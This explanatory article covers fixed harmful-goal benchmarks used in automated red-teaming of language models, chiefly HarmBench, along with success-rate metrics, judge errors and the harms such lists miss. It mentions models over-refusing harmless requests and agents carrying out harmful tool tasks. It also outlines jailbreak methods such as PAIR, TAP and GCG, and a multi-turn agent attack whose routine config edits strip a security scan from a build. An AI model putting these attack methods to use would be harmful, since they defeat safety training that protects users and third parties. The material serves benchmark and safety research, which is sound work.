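# Fixed harmful-goal benchmarks such as HarmBench and the coverage of automated red-teaming

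## What is an attack goal, and how does automated red-teaming use it?

Red-teaming means attacking a system under controlled conditions to find its weaknesses and fix them. Companies that develop large language models (programs, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produce text in reply to text) use it to learn whether a model will do things they trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon or writing malicious code. At first, people wrote each attempt by hand. In automated red-teaming, software, usually a second language model, writes the attempts and can produce hundreds of thousands of them.

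Automated red-teaming software needs an attack goal, and many tools take theirs from a published list of harmful requests. The best known of these lists, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), has 510 entries. Results from a test built on such a list apply to the entries on it. Whether they also apply to unlisted harms is harder to determine and depends on the details of how these tests work.

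### One run, step by step

The model under test is the target model. An attack goal is a description of one harmful thing that the tester tries to make it do, for instance writing an email that impersonates a bank in order to collect passwords. (Mazeika and colleagues call this a behaviour. Other researchers call it an objective, a query or a base prompt.) A typical run goes like this:

1. The tester picks an attack goal from the list.
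2. An attacker model writes test cases for it. A test case is one concrete input for the target model. It may ask for the email outright, or it may wrap the request in a story or an appeal to authority.
3. The software sends each test case to the target model and stores the response.
4. A judge compares each response with the goal and records a success or a failure. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal, a trained classifier or another language model.
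5. The software counts the successes, and the tester moves on to the next goal.

A test case that gets past the target model's safety training is called a jailbreak. Many methods repeat steps 2 to 4. The attacker model receives the failed attempt, the target model's response and the judge's score, and uses them to write a new attempt.

Automated red-teaming relies on a judge to decide which attacks succeeded, and judges make mistakes. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) compared six automatic judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 pairs of prompt and response. GPT-4 agreed with the annotators 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, agreed 76% of the time and missed 47% of the responses that the annotators counted as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard, because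 it wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless responses and because anyone can download it and repeat the experiment. The choice is defensible, but the missed jailbreaks lower the reported success rates.

### Two ways to count the successes

The usual summary of a run is the attack success rate, or ASR. For a single attack goal, Mazeika and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

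where $y$ is the goal, $g$ is the method that produced the test cases $x_1,\dots,x_N$, $f$ is the target model, and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is a rate per test case. For a list of $M$ goals with $N$ test cases each, the tester can average it over the goals. Or the tester can ask how many goals fell at all, and count a goal as achieved if at least one of its test cases worked:

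$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{goal}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{i}\;c\big(f(x_{ij}),\,y_j\big)$$

The two ways of calculating ASR can give very different results. In an invented example with ten goals and 50 test cases per goal, the successes per goal are 20, 12, 9, 7, 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The ASR is 12% if we count successful test cases (60 of 500), but 80% if we count goals with at least one success (eight of ten). Both figures are correct, but the second gives a goal with one success the same weight as a goal with 20.

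Published papers do not always make clear which figure they report. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call the name itself misleading, since what most studies report is the share of goals met and not the share of attacks that worked. One of their cases is a 2023 paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, against 31% for an older one, GCG. The new method drew 392 responses per goal and kept the best. The older one got a single response. If a response has even a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 draws is

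$$1-(1-0.01)^{392}\approx 0.98$$

so the comparison says little about which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried using no attack at all. They put 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, sampled 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output more random, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model with about the same number of attempts, though under a different judge. A per-goal ASR means very little unless the number of attempts stands next to it.

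The judge's errors feed into the figure as well. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the rate that the judge will report on average is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. With the error rates that Chao and colleagues measured for Llama Guard (53% and 7%), a true rate of 50% per test case would come out as 30%. Error rates can also differ from one target model to another, in which case two equally vulnerable models get different scores.

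These corrections don't address a more basic limit, which is that the 12% and the 80% in the example describe only those ten goals. An attack on an eleventh goal might succeed on the first attempt or never. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate, in which the listed goals represent a wider distribution of goals that the tester cares about. This works if the list resembles the distribution. But nobody draws a list of attack goals at random from the goal space, meaning all the harmful things that someone could get a model to do, because nobody has a catalogue of them.

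### Searching for wordings and searching for goals

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 120 papers, describes automated red-teaming as a search problem with a space of candidates, a criterion for success, and an operation that produces the next candidate from the last. This description is useful because it makes clear that one might search for two different things.

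A search over wordings holds the attack goal $y$ fixed and looks for a test case $x$ such that $c(f(x),y)=1$. In the bank email example, every test case asks for the same email, but the wording changes. A search over goals leaves $y$ open and looks for harmful things the target model can be made to do, including things the tester had not thought of.

Searching over goals also requires searching over wordings, because the only way to find out whether an attack can achieve a new goal is to try some test cases for it. Searching over goals therefore takes more compute. Its failures are also harder to interpret, because if no test case works, the target model may be robust on that goal or the attacker model may be weak.

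Most published attack methods search only over wordings. Mazeika and colleagues define the task as starting from "a given behavior", and they observe that most earlier automated methods can be compared directly on how well they elicit specific behaviours. This is possible because each method accepts a goal from outside. In the five steps above, the goal enters at step 1, and steps 2 to 5 cannot add another.

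### How the list came in

Early automated red-teaming of language models did not use a fixed list of attack goals. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues, mainly at DeepMind, tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They also used Gopher as the attacker, prompting it to continue a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated half a million distinct questions. A classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, giving 18,444 failures. The researchers had not specified what kind of offence to look for, so insults, discriminatory jokes and sexual remarks to the user all counted equally.

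Perez and colleagues also trained the attacker model by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's score as the reward. In the most aggressive setting, more than 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker model had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. Rewarding any flagged output trains the attacker model to find one thing that works and repeat it, which is why later researchers added a reward for diversity.

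Even without a list of goals, the classifier limited which harms the search could find. Perez and colleagues also checked the replies to the same half million questions for runs of 13 consecutive words from the training data. They found 1,709 replies that leaked such text, a harm that a classifier for offensive language is not designed to catch. For some other harms, they steered the attacker model by changing its prompt. For example, questions about phone numbers drew replies containing a phone number 3,206 times in 100,000. Even then, they were looking for a whole class of failure, and any reply that matched the pattern counted.

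*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, July 2023) introduced AdvBench to measure its attack. The benchmark contains 500 harmful behaviours, written as instructions, and 500 harmful strings that the target model has to reproduce exactly. An uncensored open model wrote most of them. The researchers wrote 50 behaviours and 100 strings themselves, then showed that model five of these at a time and had it generate ten similar ones. For the behaviours, a test case succeeds if the target model makes a reasonable attempt to carry out the instruction. Zou and colleagues added that the benchmark might need adjusting as developers change what their models should refuse.

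Lists of this kind probably caught on because they make the task more definite for both the judge and the search. The classifier in the 2022 experiments had to classify replies as offensive or not, and offensiveness is a vague, open-ended category. With an attack goal, the judge checks whether the response does a specific thing. This is still not trivial, and judges sometimes disagree, but the question is definite. The search can move closer to the goal or further from it, and can stop when the judge records a success. Researchers can also compare two methods by running them on the same goals and counting the successes.

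A list also lets the tester hold some goals back to check whether an attack works on goals it wasn't optimised for. Zou and colleagues optimised a single attack against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 25 AdvBench behaviours. It succeeded on 88% of those and on 84% of 100 held-out behaviours. But the held-out goals came from the same generator as the training goals, so the result is evidence only about goals of the AdvBench type, which are a much narrower set than all possible attack goals.

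Later methods kept the listed goal fixed and varied the wording of the prompt. Chao and colleagues published PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) in October 2023. PAIR includes the goal in the attacker model's instructions and also uses it to judge responses. The attacker model writes a prompt, receives the response and a score, and revises the prompt. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each with up to three rounds, so it uses at most 90 queries per goal. In the July 2024 version of the paper, on 100 goals from another fixed list, JailbreakBench, PAIR succeeded on 88% of goals against Vicuna-13B, 48% against a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and none against Claude 2.1. All of these models are long out of date.

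*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, two months after PAIR. In TAP, the attacker model writes four variants of each prompt, a second model discards the unpromising ones, and the target model answers the rest. The ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 AdvBench requests. Against the June 2023 version of GPT-4, PAIR succeeded on 60% and TAP on 90%. TAP therefore achieved at least 15 goals that had looked out of reach when PAIR failed on them.

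TAP's filtering step checks whether each new prompt still asks for the same information as the original request, and deletes the prompt if it does not. Attacker models evidently drift from the original request often, because without this check TAP's success rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 72% and the average number of queries rose from 22.5 to 55.4. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) still uses TAP as its background method and keeps the filter for off-goal rewrites. The filter is plainly right for a search over wordings, and most of what it removes is probably harmless (Mehrotra and colleagues give the example of a request about damaging a stop sign that turns into one about repairing it). But it would also remove a prompt that had strayed into a different harm that was not on the list, and the target model would never receive that prompt.

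## What is in HarmBench, and how were its goals chosen?

With a filter like TAP's, the people who write the list of goals decide which harms the test can find. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, wrote HarmBench's list. They mainly wanted to make attack methods comparable, because at the time nobody could say which published method worked best.

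### The problem of comparison

Ten earlier papers on automated attacks used at least nine different evaluation setups. One ran all of AdvBench and counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Two others used 50 AdvBench entries and had GPT-4 judge the responses. A fourth used 40 goals of its own and judged the responses by hand. Each paper compared its method with a few others at most, and these comparisons rarely overlapped.

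Even with the same goals and the same judge, results could differ because earlier papers had no standard limit on the length of the target model's responses. Mazeika and colleagues found that this limit alone could change an ASR by up to 30% when the judge searched for refusal phrases. Presumably a short limit cuts some responses off before the refusal appears, and the judge then counts them as successes. HarmBench sets the limit at 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and has the target model always pick the most likely next token, so that a test case gets the same response every time.

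Mazeika and colleagues had three aims: breadth, comparability and robust metrics. Breadth means a wide variety of harms. Most earlier lists had fewer than 100 distinct goals. AdvBench has 520 entries in the version that later papers use, but only 58 remained after Mazeika and colleagues merged those with the same goal. They fixed the settings to make results comparable.

Robust metrics require a judge that is hard to fool. Mazeika and colleagues tested several judges on three kinds of response: a refusal that turns into compliance, a random harmless paragraph, and a harmful answer to a different request. A judge that searches for refusal phrases classified only 28% of the harmless paragraphs correctly, because it counts any response without such a phrase as harmful. GPT-4, with the prompt from the PAIR paper, classified all of the harmless paragraphs correctly but only 79% of the answers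 to different requests. Mazeika and colleagues then trained their own judge, a version of Llama 2 13B, to reproduce GPT-4's verdicts under more detailed instructions. It scored at least 93% on all three kinds. They also supply a second judge for attack methods that need feedback during the search, and they forbid optimising an attack against the first.

### The 510 goals

Of the 510 goals, 400 are text only and 110 come with an image. Mazeika and colleagues sort them in two ways. The functional categories describe the form of the request:

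| Functional category | Goals | For development | For the final test | What the target model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 40 | 160 | A short request that makes sense by itself |
| Contextual | 100 | 20 | 80 | A request and a passage of text that it refers to |
| Copyright | 100 | 20 | 80 | A request to reproduce a protected book or song lyric |
| Multimodal | 110 | 20 | 90 | A request and an image that it refers to |
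| Total | 510 | 100 | 410 | |

One contextual goal combines a profile of an invented voter with a request for an email that is tailored to that person and makes false claims of election fraud. The standard goals are much plainer, and Mazeika and colleagues modelled them on AdvBench and on the list from the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition that some of the team had organised.

The seven semantic categories describe the harm: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment and bullying, illegal activities, and general harm. Some are very broad. "Illegal activities" ranges from vandalism to human trafficking, and "general harm" includes graphic content, unsafe practices and violations of privacy.

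Developers of attacks and defences may tune their methods on the 100 development goals, but not on the other 410 or on anything with the same meaning as those goals. Without this rule, researchers could adjust an attack by hand for each goal, and the method would no longer be automated.

### From usage policies to a list

To choose HarmBench's goals, the researchers first used GPT-4 to condense the acceptable use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI into one summary. Several researchers then wrote goals by hand, using the summary as a guide. Each goal had to break a law or a widely held norm, so that most reasonable people would not want a public model to carry it out.

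Mazeika and colleagues then filtered the candidates several times for what they call dual-intent behaviours, which are requests that people make for both good and bad reasons. For example, criminals use encryption functions in ransomware, but security software needs them too, so a developer is unlikely to make a model refuse to write one. If such a request were on the list, compliance would count as a successful attack even though nothing had gone wrong. The researchers removed or rewrote candidates until it was highly unlikely that most people would want the result for a harmless purpose. They found that dual-intent requests were a pervasive problem in earlier lists.

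HarmBench's developers also considered whether a model would give an attacker anything that a search engine would not. One of them spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 randomly chosen goals from each of three sets. Searching was enough to meet 55% of the sampled goals from MaliciousInstruct (an older list of 100), 50% of those from AdvBench and none of HarmBench's contextual goals. Each contextual goal comes with a passage that makes the task so specific that no web page is likely to cover it.

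This check was small, and one of the list's authors ran it. If a search engine could answer one in ten contextual goals, a sample of 20 would still include none of those goals about 12% of the time. But the gap between this list and the other two is too large to be chance. The check did not cover HarmBench's 200 standard goals, which were partly modeled on AdvBench, so a similar share of them may well be searchable. Mazeika and colleagues relied on the contextual and multimodal goals, 210 of the 510, to supply harms that a search engine could not, and did not require every goal to pass.

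HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the goal as a success even if the result is useless, such as malicious code that doesn't run. This prevents a model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent. For copyright goals, however, a separate program compares the response with the protected text and records a success only if that text appears in the response.

### The first study

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, including R2D2, a model they had trained to resist attacks. They kept the goals, judge and settings the same throughout. The models date from around 2023, so the attack success rates are a poor guide to current models. But the study was the first large comparison of this kind, and it found that none of the attacks worked on every model and that each model was vulnerable to at least one of them.

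AutoDAN, which uses a genetic algorithm to generate new prompts from handwritten jailbreaks, had an ASR per test case of 75% over the 400 text goals against Zephyr 7B, an open model with no specific safety training. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, it had 0.5%. GCG, the attack for which Zou and colleagues built AdvBench, reached 69.5% and 32.5% on the same two models. Testing on only one of these models would therefore have given a misleading estimate of AutoDAN's effectiveness and of how it compares with GCG.

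In six model families, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were not consistently harder to attack than smaller ones, contrary to earlier findings. How hard the models were to attack differed a great deal between families, which suggests that training matters more than size.

These comparisons would not have worked if each method had been tested on different goals. On the June 2023 version of GPT-4, plain requests with no attack succeeded on 10% of the standard goals and 52% of the contextual ones. PAIR raised the rate on standard goals to 38.5% per test case, a smaller increase than the one from switching to contextual goals. A researcher who sent plain requests for contextual goals would therefore have reported a higher ASR than one who ran PAIR on standard goals, and might have concluded that PAIR was worse than no attack.

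The mix of harms also affects which model looks safer. Average success rates were similar across most semantic categories, but the easiest category to elicit varied by model. It was misinformation for Llama 2 and the GPT models, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs for Baichuan 2 and Starling. A list with twice as many misinformation goals would have made Llama 2 look less safe.

The study's ranking is less certain for two reasons. Some attack methods normally use a closed model as attacker or judge, but Mazeika and colleagues substituted an open one, Mixtral 8x7B, to save money, and they concede that this may have weakened those methods. The low success rates against Claude and Gemini also partly reflect filters in the companies' interfaces, which the testers could not switch off.

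### What the design rules out

Using a fixed list of goals made the comparison possible, but several choices about what to include narrowed that list. The researchers based the goals on four companies' policies at the time, so a harm that none of the four had yet prohibited was unlikely to be included.

HarmBench filters out dual-intent requests. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because getting an answer isn't a successful attack if the developer wants the model to give it. But malicious users can also send dual-intent requests, and HarmBench doesn't measure how a model handles them.

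HarmBench also judges single responses, but many current systems also take actions. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Code and Codex, two commercial products that use a language model to edit files and run commands. It describes a six-turn attack in which each turn is a routine edit to a configuration file, but together the edits remove a security scan from the software's build process. A judge that compared each response with a harmful goal would probably find nothing wrong with any of the six. Mao and colleagues therefore tested on three other fixed sets (AgentHazard, AgentDyn and DTap), whose judges can consider the agent's actions and the state in which it leaves the system.

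### Using part of the list

Later papers often use only part of HarmBench, and readers can usually guess which part from the number of goals. A paper with 200 goals most likely used the standard category. A total of 240 matches the standard and contextual goals of the final test (160 plus 80). *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) used 300, which would fit the standard goals plus one of the two other text categories.

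Researchers have good reasons to leave out some goals, since many target models cannot read images and copyright goals need their own judge. But the selection changes the result. AutoDAN's success rate against Zephyr rises from 75% to 97.5% when only the standard goals are counted, because it succeeded on only 9% of the copyright goals. For plain requests to GPT-4, the rate falls from 21% on all 400 text goals to 10% on the standard ones.

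Researchers who keep only the 200 standard goals also discard every goal that Mazeika and colleagues added to go beyond what a search engine can do. They are left with a cleaner and more varied AdvBench. "Tested on HarmBench" can therefore mean quite different things, and readers need to know which goals the researchers kept.

### Two smaller lists from the same year

Two other lists are widely used, and their makers had different priorities. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, wanted reproducible results, so they published the attack prompts along with the goals. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, thought most published success rates were exaggerated and wanted a stricter test.

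| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goals | 510 | 100 | 313 |
| Categories of harm | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| Policies consulted | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection AI | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepInfra |
| Origin of the goals | Written by hand, 200 of them on the model of older lists | 55% new, 27% from HarmBench and the 2023 competition, 18% from AdvBench | 70% new, 10% from AdvBench, the rest from other sources |
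| A success is | A clear attempt at the goal | A response that Llama-3-70B judges unsafe | A specific and convincing answer |

Unlike HarmBench, JailbreakBench pairs each harmful goal with a harmless request on the same topic. One harmful goal is a business plan for a fake charity, and its counterpart is a description of businesses that have misused donations. The pairs help researchers spot a model that refuses everything near a sensitive subject. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna refused 9%, so part of Llama-2's good record against attacks may come from refusing too much.

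Chao and colleagues also tested HarmBench's judge on 300 prompt-response pairs. It agreed with their annotators on 78%, well below the 93% that Mazeika and colleagues had measured on their own data. Many of its errors were false alarms on the 100 harmless pairs that superficially resembled harmful ones. The two figures are compatible because the sets of responses were so different, but they suggest that the judge works best on the kind of material it was built for.

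StrongREJECT's goals differ most from HarmBench's contextual ones. Souly and colleagues accepted a goal only if a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. They wanted judges to be able to check the facts and other researchers to be able to publish the responses without spreading anything dangerous. HarmBench's contextual goals are closer to cases where a model would give an attacker real help, but it is harder to tell whether the help is any good.

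Souly and colleagues also required that the latest models from the major companies refuse each request when asked plainly, so that any successful attack had to get past a refusal. This requirement also excluded harmful requests that those models were already answering.

The three lists share sources, so they are less independent than they appear from their separate names. Nearly half of JailbreakBench comes from AdvBench, HarmBench and the 2023 competition, and all three research groups consulted OpenAI's policies. Results on the lists can still differ widely. Against Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded on 34.5% of HarmBench's standard goals and 3% of JailbreakBench's goals. Chao and colleagues attribute GCG's lower rates mainly to harder goals and a stricter judge. Their limit of 150 tokens per response, compared with HarmBench's 512, may also have contributed.

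### Still in use in 2026

Researchers still use these lists and the older AdvBench. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (February 2026) combined its 300 HarmBench goals with all 520 AdvBench entries. *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants* (2025) assembled 110 test goals from AdvBench and the short version of StrongREJECT, and used JailbreakBench to build the attacker's initial experience. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) calls AdvBench "a de facto standard benchmark". These examples don't show how common the practice is, and they come from jailbreak research, where such lists are expected. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) cover a wider field, including conventional cybersecurity, in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*. They name HarmBench among five datasets that red-teaming studies refer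 to, but found few mentions of any of them.

Mazeika and colleagues' hope for comparable results has been only partly met. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on the same 50 AdvBench requests against three open models. One attack translates the request into a language that is rare in training data. Its ASR per goal was 96% when the judge searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria. When Nguyen and colleagues read the responses to this attack from one of the models, Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 merely translated the request back into English. Both judges were applied to the same goals, so a shared list of goals does not make results comparable if the judges differ. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, likewise describes success rates as difficult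 to compare across benchmarks because the categories of harm, choice of attacks and scoring rules differ.

Old lists survive partly because researchers need earlier results to compare new methods with. *Causal Front-Door Adjustment for Robust Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) used HarmBench for its main experiments and AdvBench to check that the attack did not depend on one benchmark. The check used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already had published results. But HarmBench's standard goals follow the pattern of AdvBench, so success on both lists is weak evidence that an attack would work for harms that appear on neither.

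## What can a fixed list of goals fail to reveal?

The lists in common use share sources, so a harm that is missing from one is often missing from the others. A list can omit a whole category of harm, or include the category but omit the specific goal that would have exposed the model. Because every model is tested on the same list, a fault that only one model has can also go unnoticed. Some harms arise only when a model uses tools, so a list of chat requests cannot describe them.

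### Categories of harm with no entry

The only way to find out what a list omits is to compare it with a longer one. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) provides a taxonomy with 314 narrow categories of risk. The categories come from eight government policies (from the European Union, the United States and China) and 16 company policies from nine AI developers. The researchers read every line without help from a language model and recorded each risk the documents named. They then grouped the 314 categories into 45 broader ones, the 45 into 16, and the 16 into four.

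*AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) matched three benchmarks against the 45 categories. HarmBench covered 12 of them. HEx-PHI, whose categories draw on OpenAI's and Meta's policies, covered 23, and SALAD-Bench, which merges eight older datasets including AdvBench, covered 32. Twenty-one of the 45 categories appeared in at most one of the three benchmarks. At least eight appeared in none, including non-consensual nudity, deterring people from taking part in democracy, unfair market practices and automated decisions about people.

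Zeng and colleagues then wrote their own benchmark, AIR-Bench, with 5,694 prompts covering all 314 categories. In one scenario, the target model acts as a bank's assistant, receives a customer's financial profile and must decide whether to approve a loan. When asked for decisions of this kind, most of the 22 models they tested in 2024 gave one without warning against relying on it. Rules in the EU, the US and China all treat such decisions as a risk. Even a strong attack could not have revealed this behavior on HarmBench, because its list of goals does not include such decisions.

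HarmBench's curators probably wouldn't count a loan assessment as an attack goal, because many people have honest reasons to want one. So part of the gap comes from a disagreement about what counts as harm. But the missing categories also included making nude images of people without their consent and keeping people from voting, which hardly anyone wants a public model to help with.

An empty category distorts the attack success rate in a way that no amount of testing can repair. Suppose that category $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the harm that a tester cares about and a share $v_k$ of the entries on the list, and that an attack achieves a share $p_k$ of the goals in that category. The tester wants to know the first of these two figures but measures the second:

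$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{wanted}}=\sum_k w_k\,p_k \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{list}}=\sum_k v_k\,p_k$$

If $v_k$ is zero, the category drops out of the second sum, whatever $p_k$ is. For example, a model might resist every attack except in one category, where it always fails. If that category has a tenth of the weight and no entry on the list, the true rate is 10% and the measured rate is zero. The measured rate would stay at zero even with 1,000 test cases per listed goal instead of ten.

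Lists that cover topics unevenly have a milder version of this problem. For *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) sorted the entries of ten earlier datasets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, into 44 topics. System intrusion, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes were heavily overrepresented. Self-harm had about a third as many entries as fraud, and crimes against animals and leaks of personal information were also scarce. They then built a balanced set of 440 requests, ten for each topic, and had to write many of them themselves because the older datasets did not contain enough. Giving every topic the same number of requests is also a choice of weights, since it makes crimes against animals count as much as fraud.

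Neither taxonomy is a neutral or complete standard. Xie and colleagues started from the categories of the older datasets and added new ones when an entry fitted nowhere, so their taxonomy could not include a harm absent from all of those datasets. AIR 2024 contains only risks that a government or a company had already named. Some of them come from Chinese rules against, for example, "subverting state power", and *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* itself describes the pressure that companies face to avoid such risks as a form of censorship. The researchers also call their taxonomy a work in progress, because policies keep changing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) criticizes AIR-Bench for not specifying what risks might emerge outside such institutional frameworks. If there are many, the figure of 12 out of 45 overestimates HarmBench's coverage.

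### Unlisted goals in a category that has entries

A benchmark can cover a category with only a few entries, and those few may not represent it well. The models in the AIR-Bench study refused requests for hate speech more consistently than any other kind, but refusal rates varied widely among the narrower categories within hate speech. Almost all models refused to attack people for their age, while many were much more willing to attack them for their occupation, gender or genetic information. A list whose only hate-speech entry concerned age would have made the whole category look safe. Results also varied within self-injury, where models generally refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

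Rare failures would escape a list of ordinary length even if someone could draw its goals at random from the whole goal space. If an attack can achieve a share $p$ of all possible goals, the chance that $n$ random goals miss every one of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The probability that 200 goals miss every failure is about 2% ($0.98^{200}$) when $p$ is 2%, but about 82% when $p$ is 0.1%. Such rare failures still matter because an attacker can choose the goal and needs only one that works.

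The uncertainty is much greater for a single category. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) tested adaptive attacks on a random sample of 50 of HarmBench's 400 text goals. Thirteen of the 50 were about copyright, five about harassment and bullying, and only three about general harm. If no attack had achieved any of those three, the true success rate in that category could still have been as high as 63%, because at that rate attacks on three random goals would all fail about 5% of the time. With ten goals per topic, as in SORRY-Bench, the equivalent limit is 26%.

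These calculations assume that benchmark goals are independent random draws, which they are not. AdvBench is especially repetitive. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) converted each entry into a vector that represents its meaning and measured how similar the vectors were, on a scale where 1 means identical. More than 45% of AdvBench's entries were near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% at 0.99, which means an almost exact copy. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with about 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. HarmBench's standard goals had 16% duplicates at that threshold, while an equally large GSM8K sample had only 3.5%.

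The repetition probably arose because Zou and colleagues made AdvBench by having a language model imitate 50 handwritten examples, a few at a time. The number of distinct goals depends on how similar two goals must be to count as duplicates. Golchin and Wetter kept 207 of the 520 for their experiments, Mazeika and colleagues had counted 58, and *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) used 50 representative ones. This number strongly affects how much evidence a clean result provides. If a model's failure rate is 2%, the probability of finding no failures is about 0.003% with 520 independent goals and 31% with 58.

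Duplicates also distort the ASR, because a goal that appears in 20 near-identical versions counts 20 times. Golchin and Wetter point out that such a group can dominate a small subset. If the target model reliably refuses the repeated goal, it looks much safer than it is.

### Faults that only one model has

A list for comparing models has to be the same for all of them, so nobody can adapt it to the faults of one. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of its main objections to testing with fixed examples. Models differ in ways that would be hard to guess. Of the more than 50 models Xie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 1.5 Flash consistently refused requests for legal advice. Zeng and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger model from the same series, was better at refusing to give medical advice than legal advice. They could find these differences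 only because their benchmarks had entries on legal advice, which many lists leave out.

Curators can also unintentionally remove the goals that would reveal such faults. StrongREJECT, for example, leaves out any goal that at least one of the major companies' latest models carried out when asked directly.

Golchin and Wetter's results suggest how much the choice of goals matters. They sent plain requests from three lists to ten models, with no attack, and had GPT-5.1 judge the responses. They had removed AdvBench's duplicates and left out the StrongREJECT goals that came from AdvBench. Five of the ten models show the pattern:

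| Target model | AdvBench (207 goals) | HarmBench, standard (200) | StrongREJECT (288) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 11.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.3% | 21.5% | 8.7% |
| Grok 4 (fast, non-reasoning) | 17.9% | 36.0% | 20.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro complied with 22 of HarmBench's 200 goals and with one of StrongREJECT's 288. The rule for choosing StrongREJECT's goals probably explains part of this difference, but the lists also differ in topics and wording. Llama 3.3 70B did worse than Qwen2.5 7B on AdvBench and better on the other two lists, so a developer's choice between the two models could depend on which list they used. Only GPT-4o had the same result on all three lists.

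### Harms that need tools or several steps

Most of HarmBench's goals describe something for the target model to write. An agent, a language model that can call software tools and act on the results, can also take harmful actions, and testing for that requires a different kind of goal. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly et al., 2024) contains 110 such goals in 11 categories, and each goal requires two to eight tools. In one, the agent has to find a supplier of forged passports and email an order. The tools are harmless imitations of a search engine, a web browser and an email program. A scoring program checks whether the agent called the right tools in the right order and emailed the right address, and a language model judges only whether the email asks for the passport.

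A list of chat requests could include one for information about forged passports, but its judge could not record whether the model placed an order for one. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that they could not simply convert existing lists, because realistic multi-step tasks differ too much from questions and answers. They also tried generating tasks with language models but found the results unrealistic, so they wrote everything by hand.

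To test whether tools change a model's behaviour, the study included chat versions of most of the tasks, on similar subjects but answerable in a single response. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat versions and 50% of the agent versions. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rates were 95.5% and 88.6%. Adding a jailbreak template widened the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then refused 73% of the chat requests but only 29.5% of the agent tasks. Claude 3 Haiku, however, refused more of the agent tasks under the same attack. The template needed small changes to work with tools, which may have affected the comparison. But without an attack, all four models tested refused chat requests more often, so a good score on a chat list would have overstated how well they refused as agents.

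Those models are from 2024, but newer ones also act on harmful requests when they have tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on HarmBench goals with a tool available. The three models made a tool call for 21% to 44% of the harmful requests. Of the responses that followed a call, 37% to 78% were harmful, depending on the model and the set-up.

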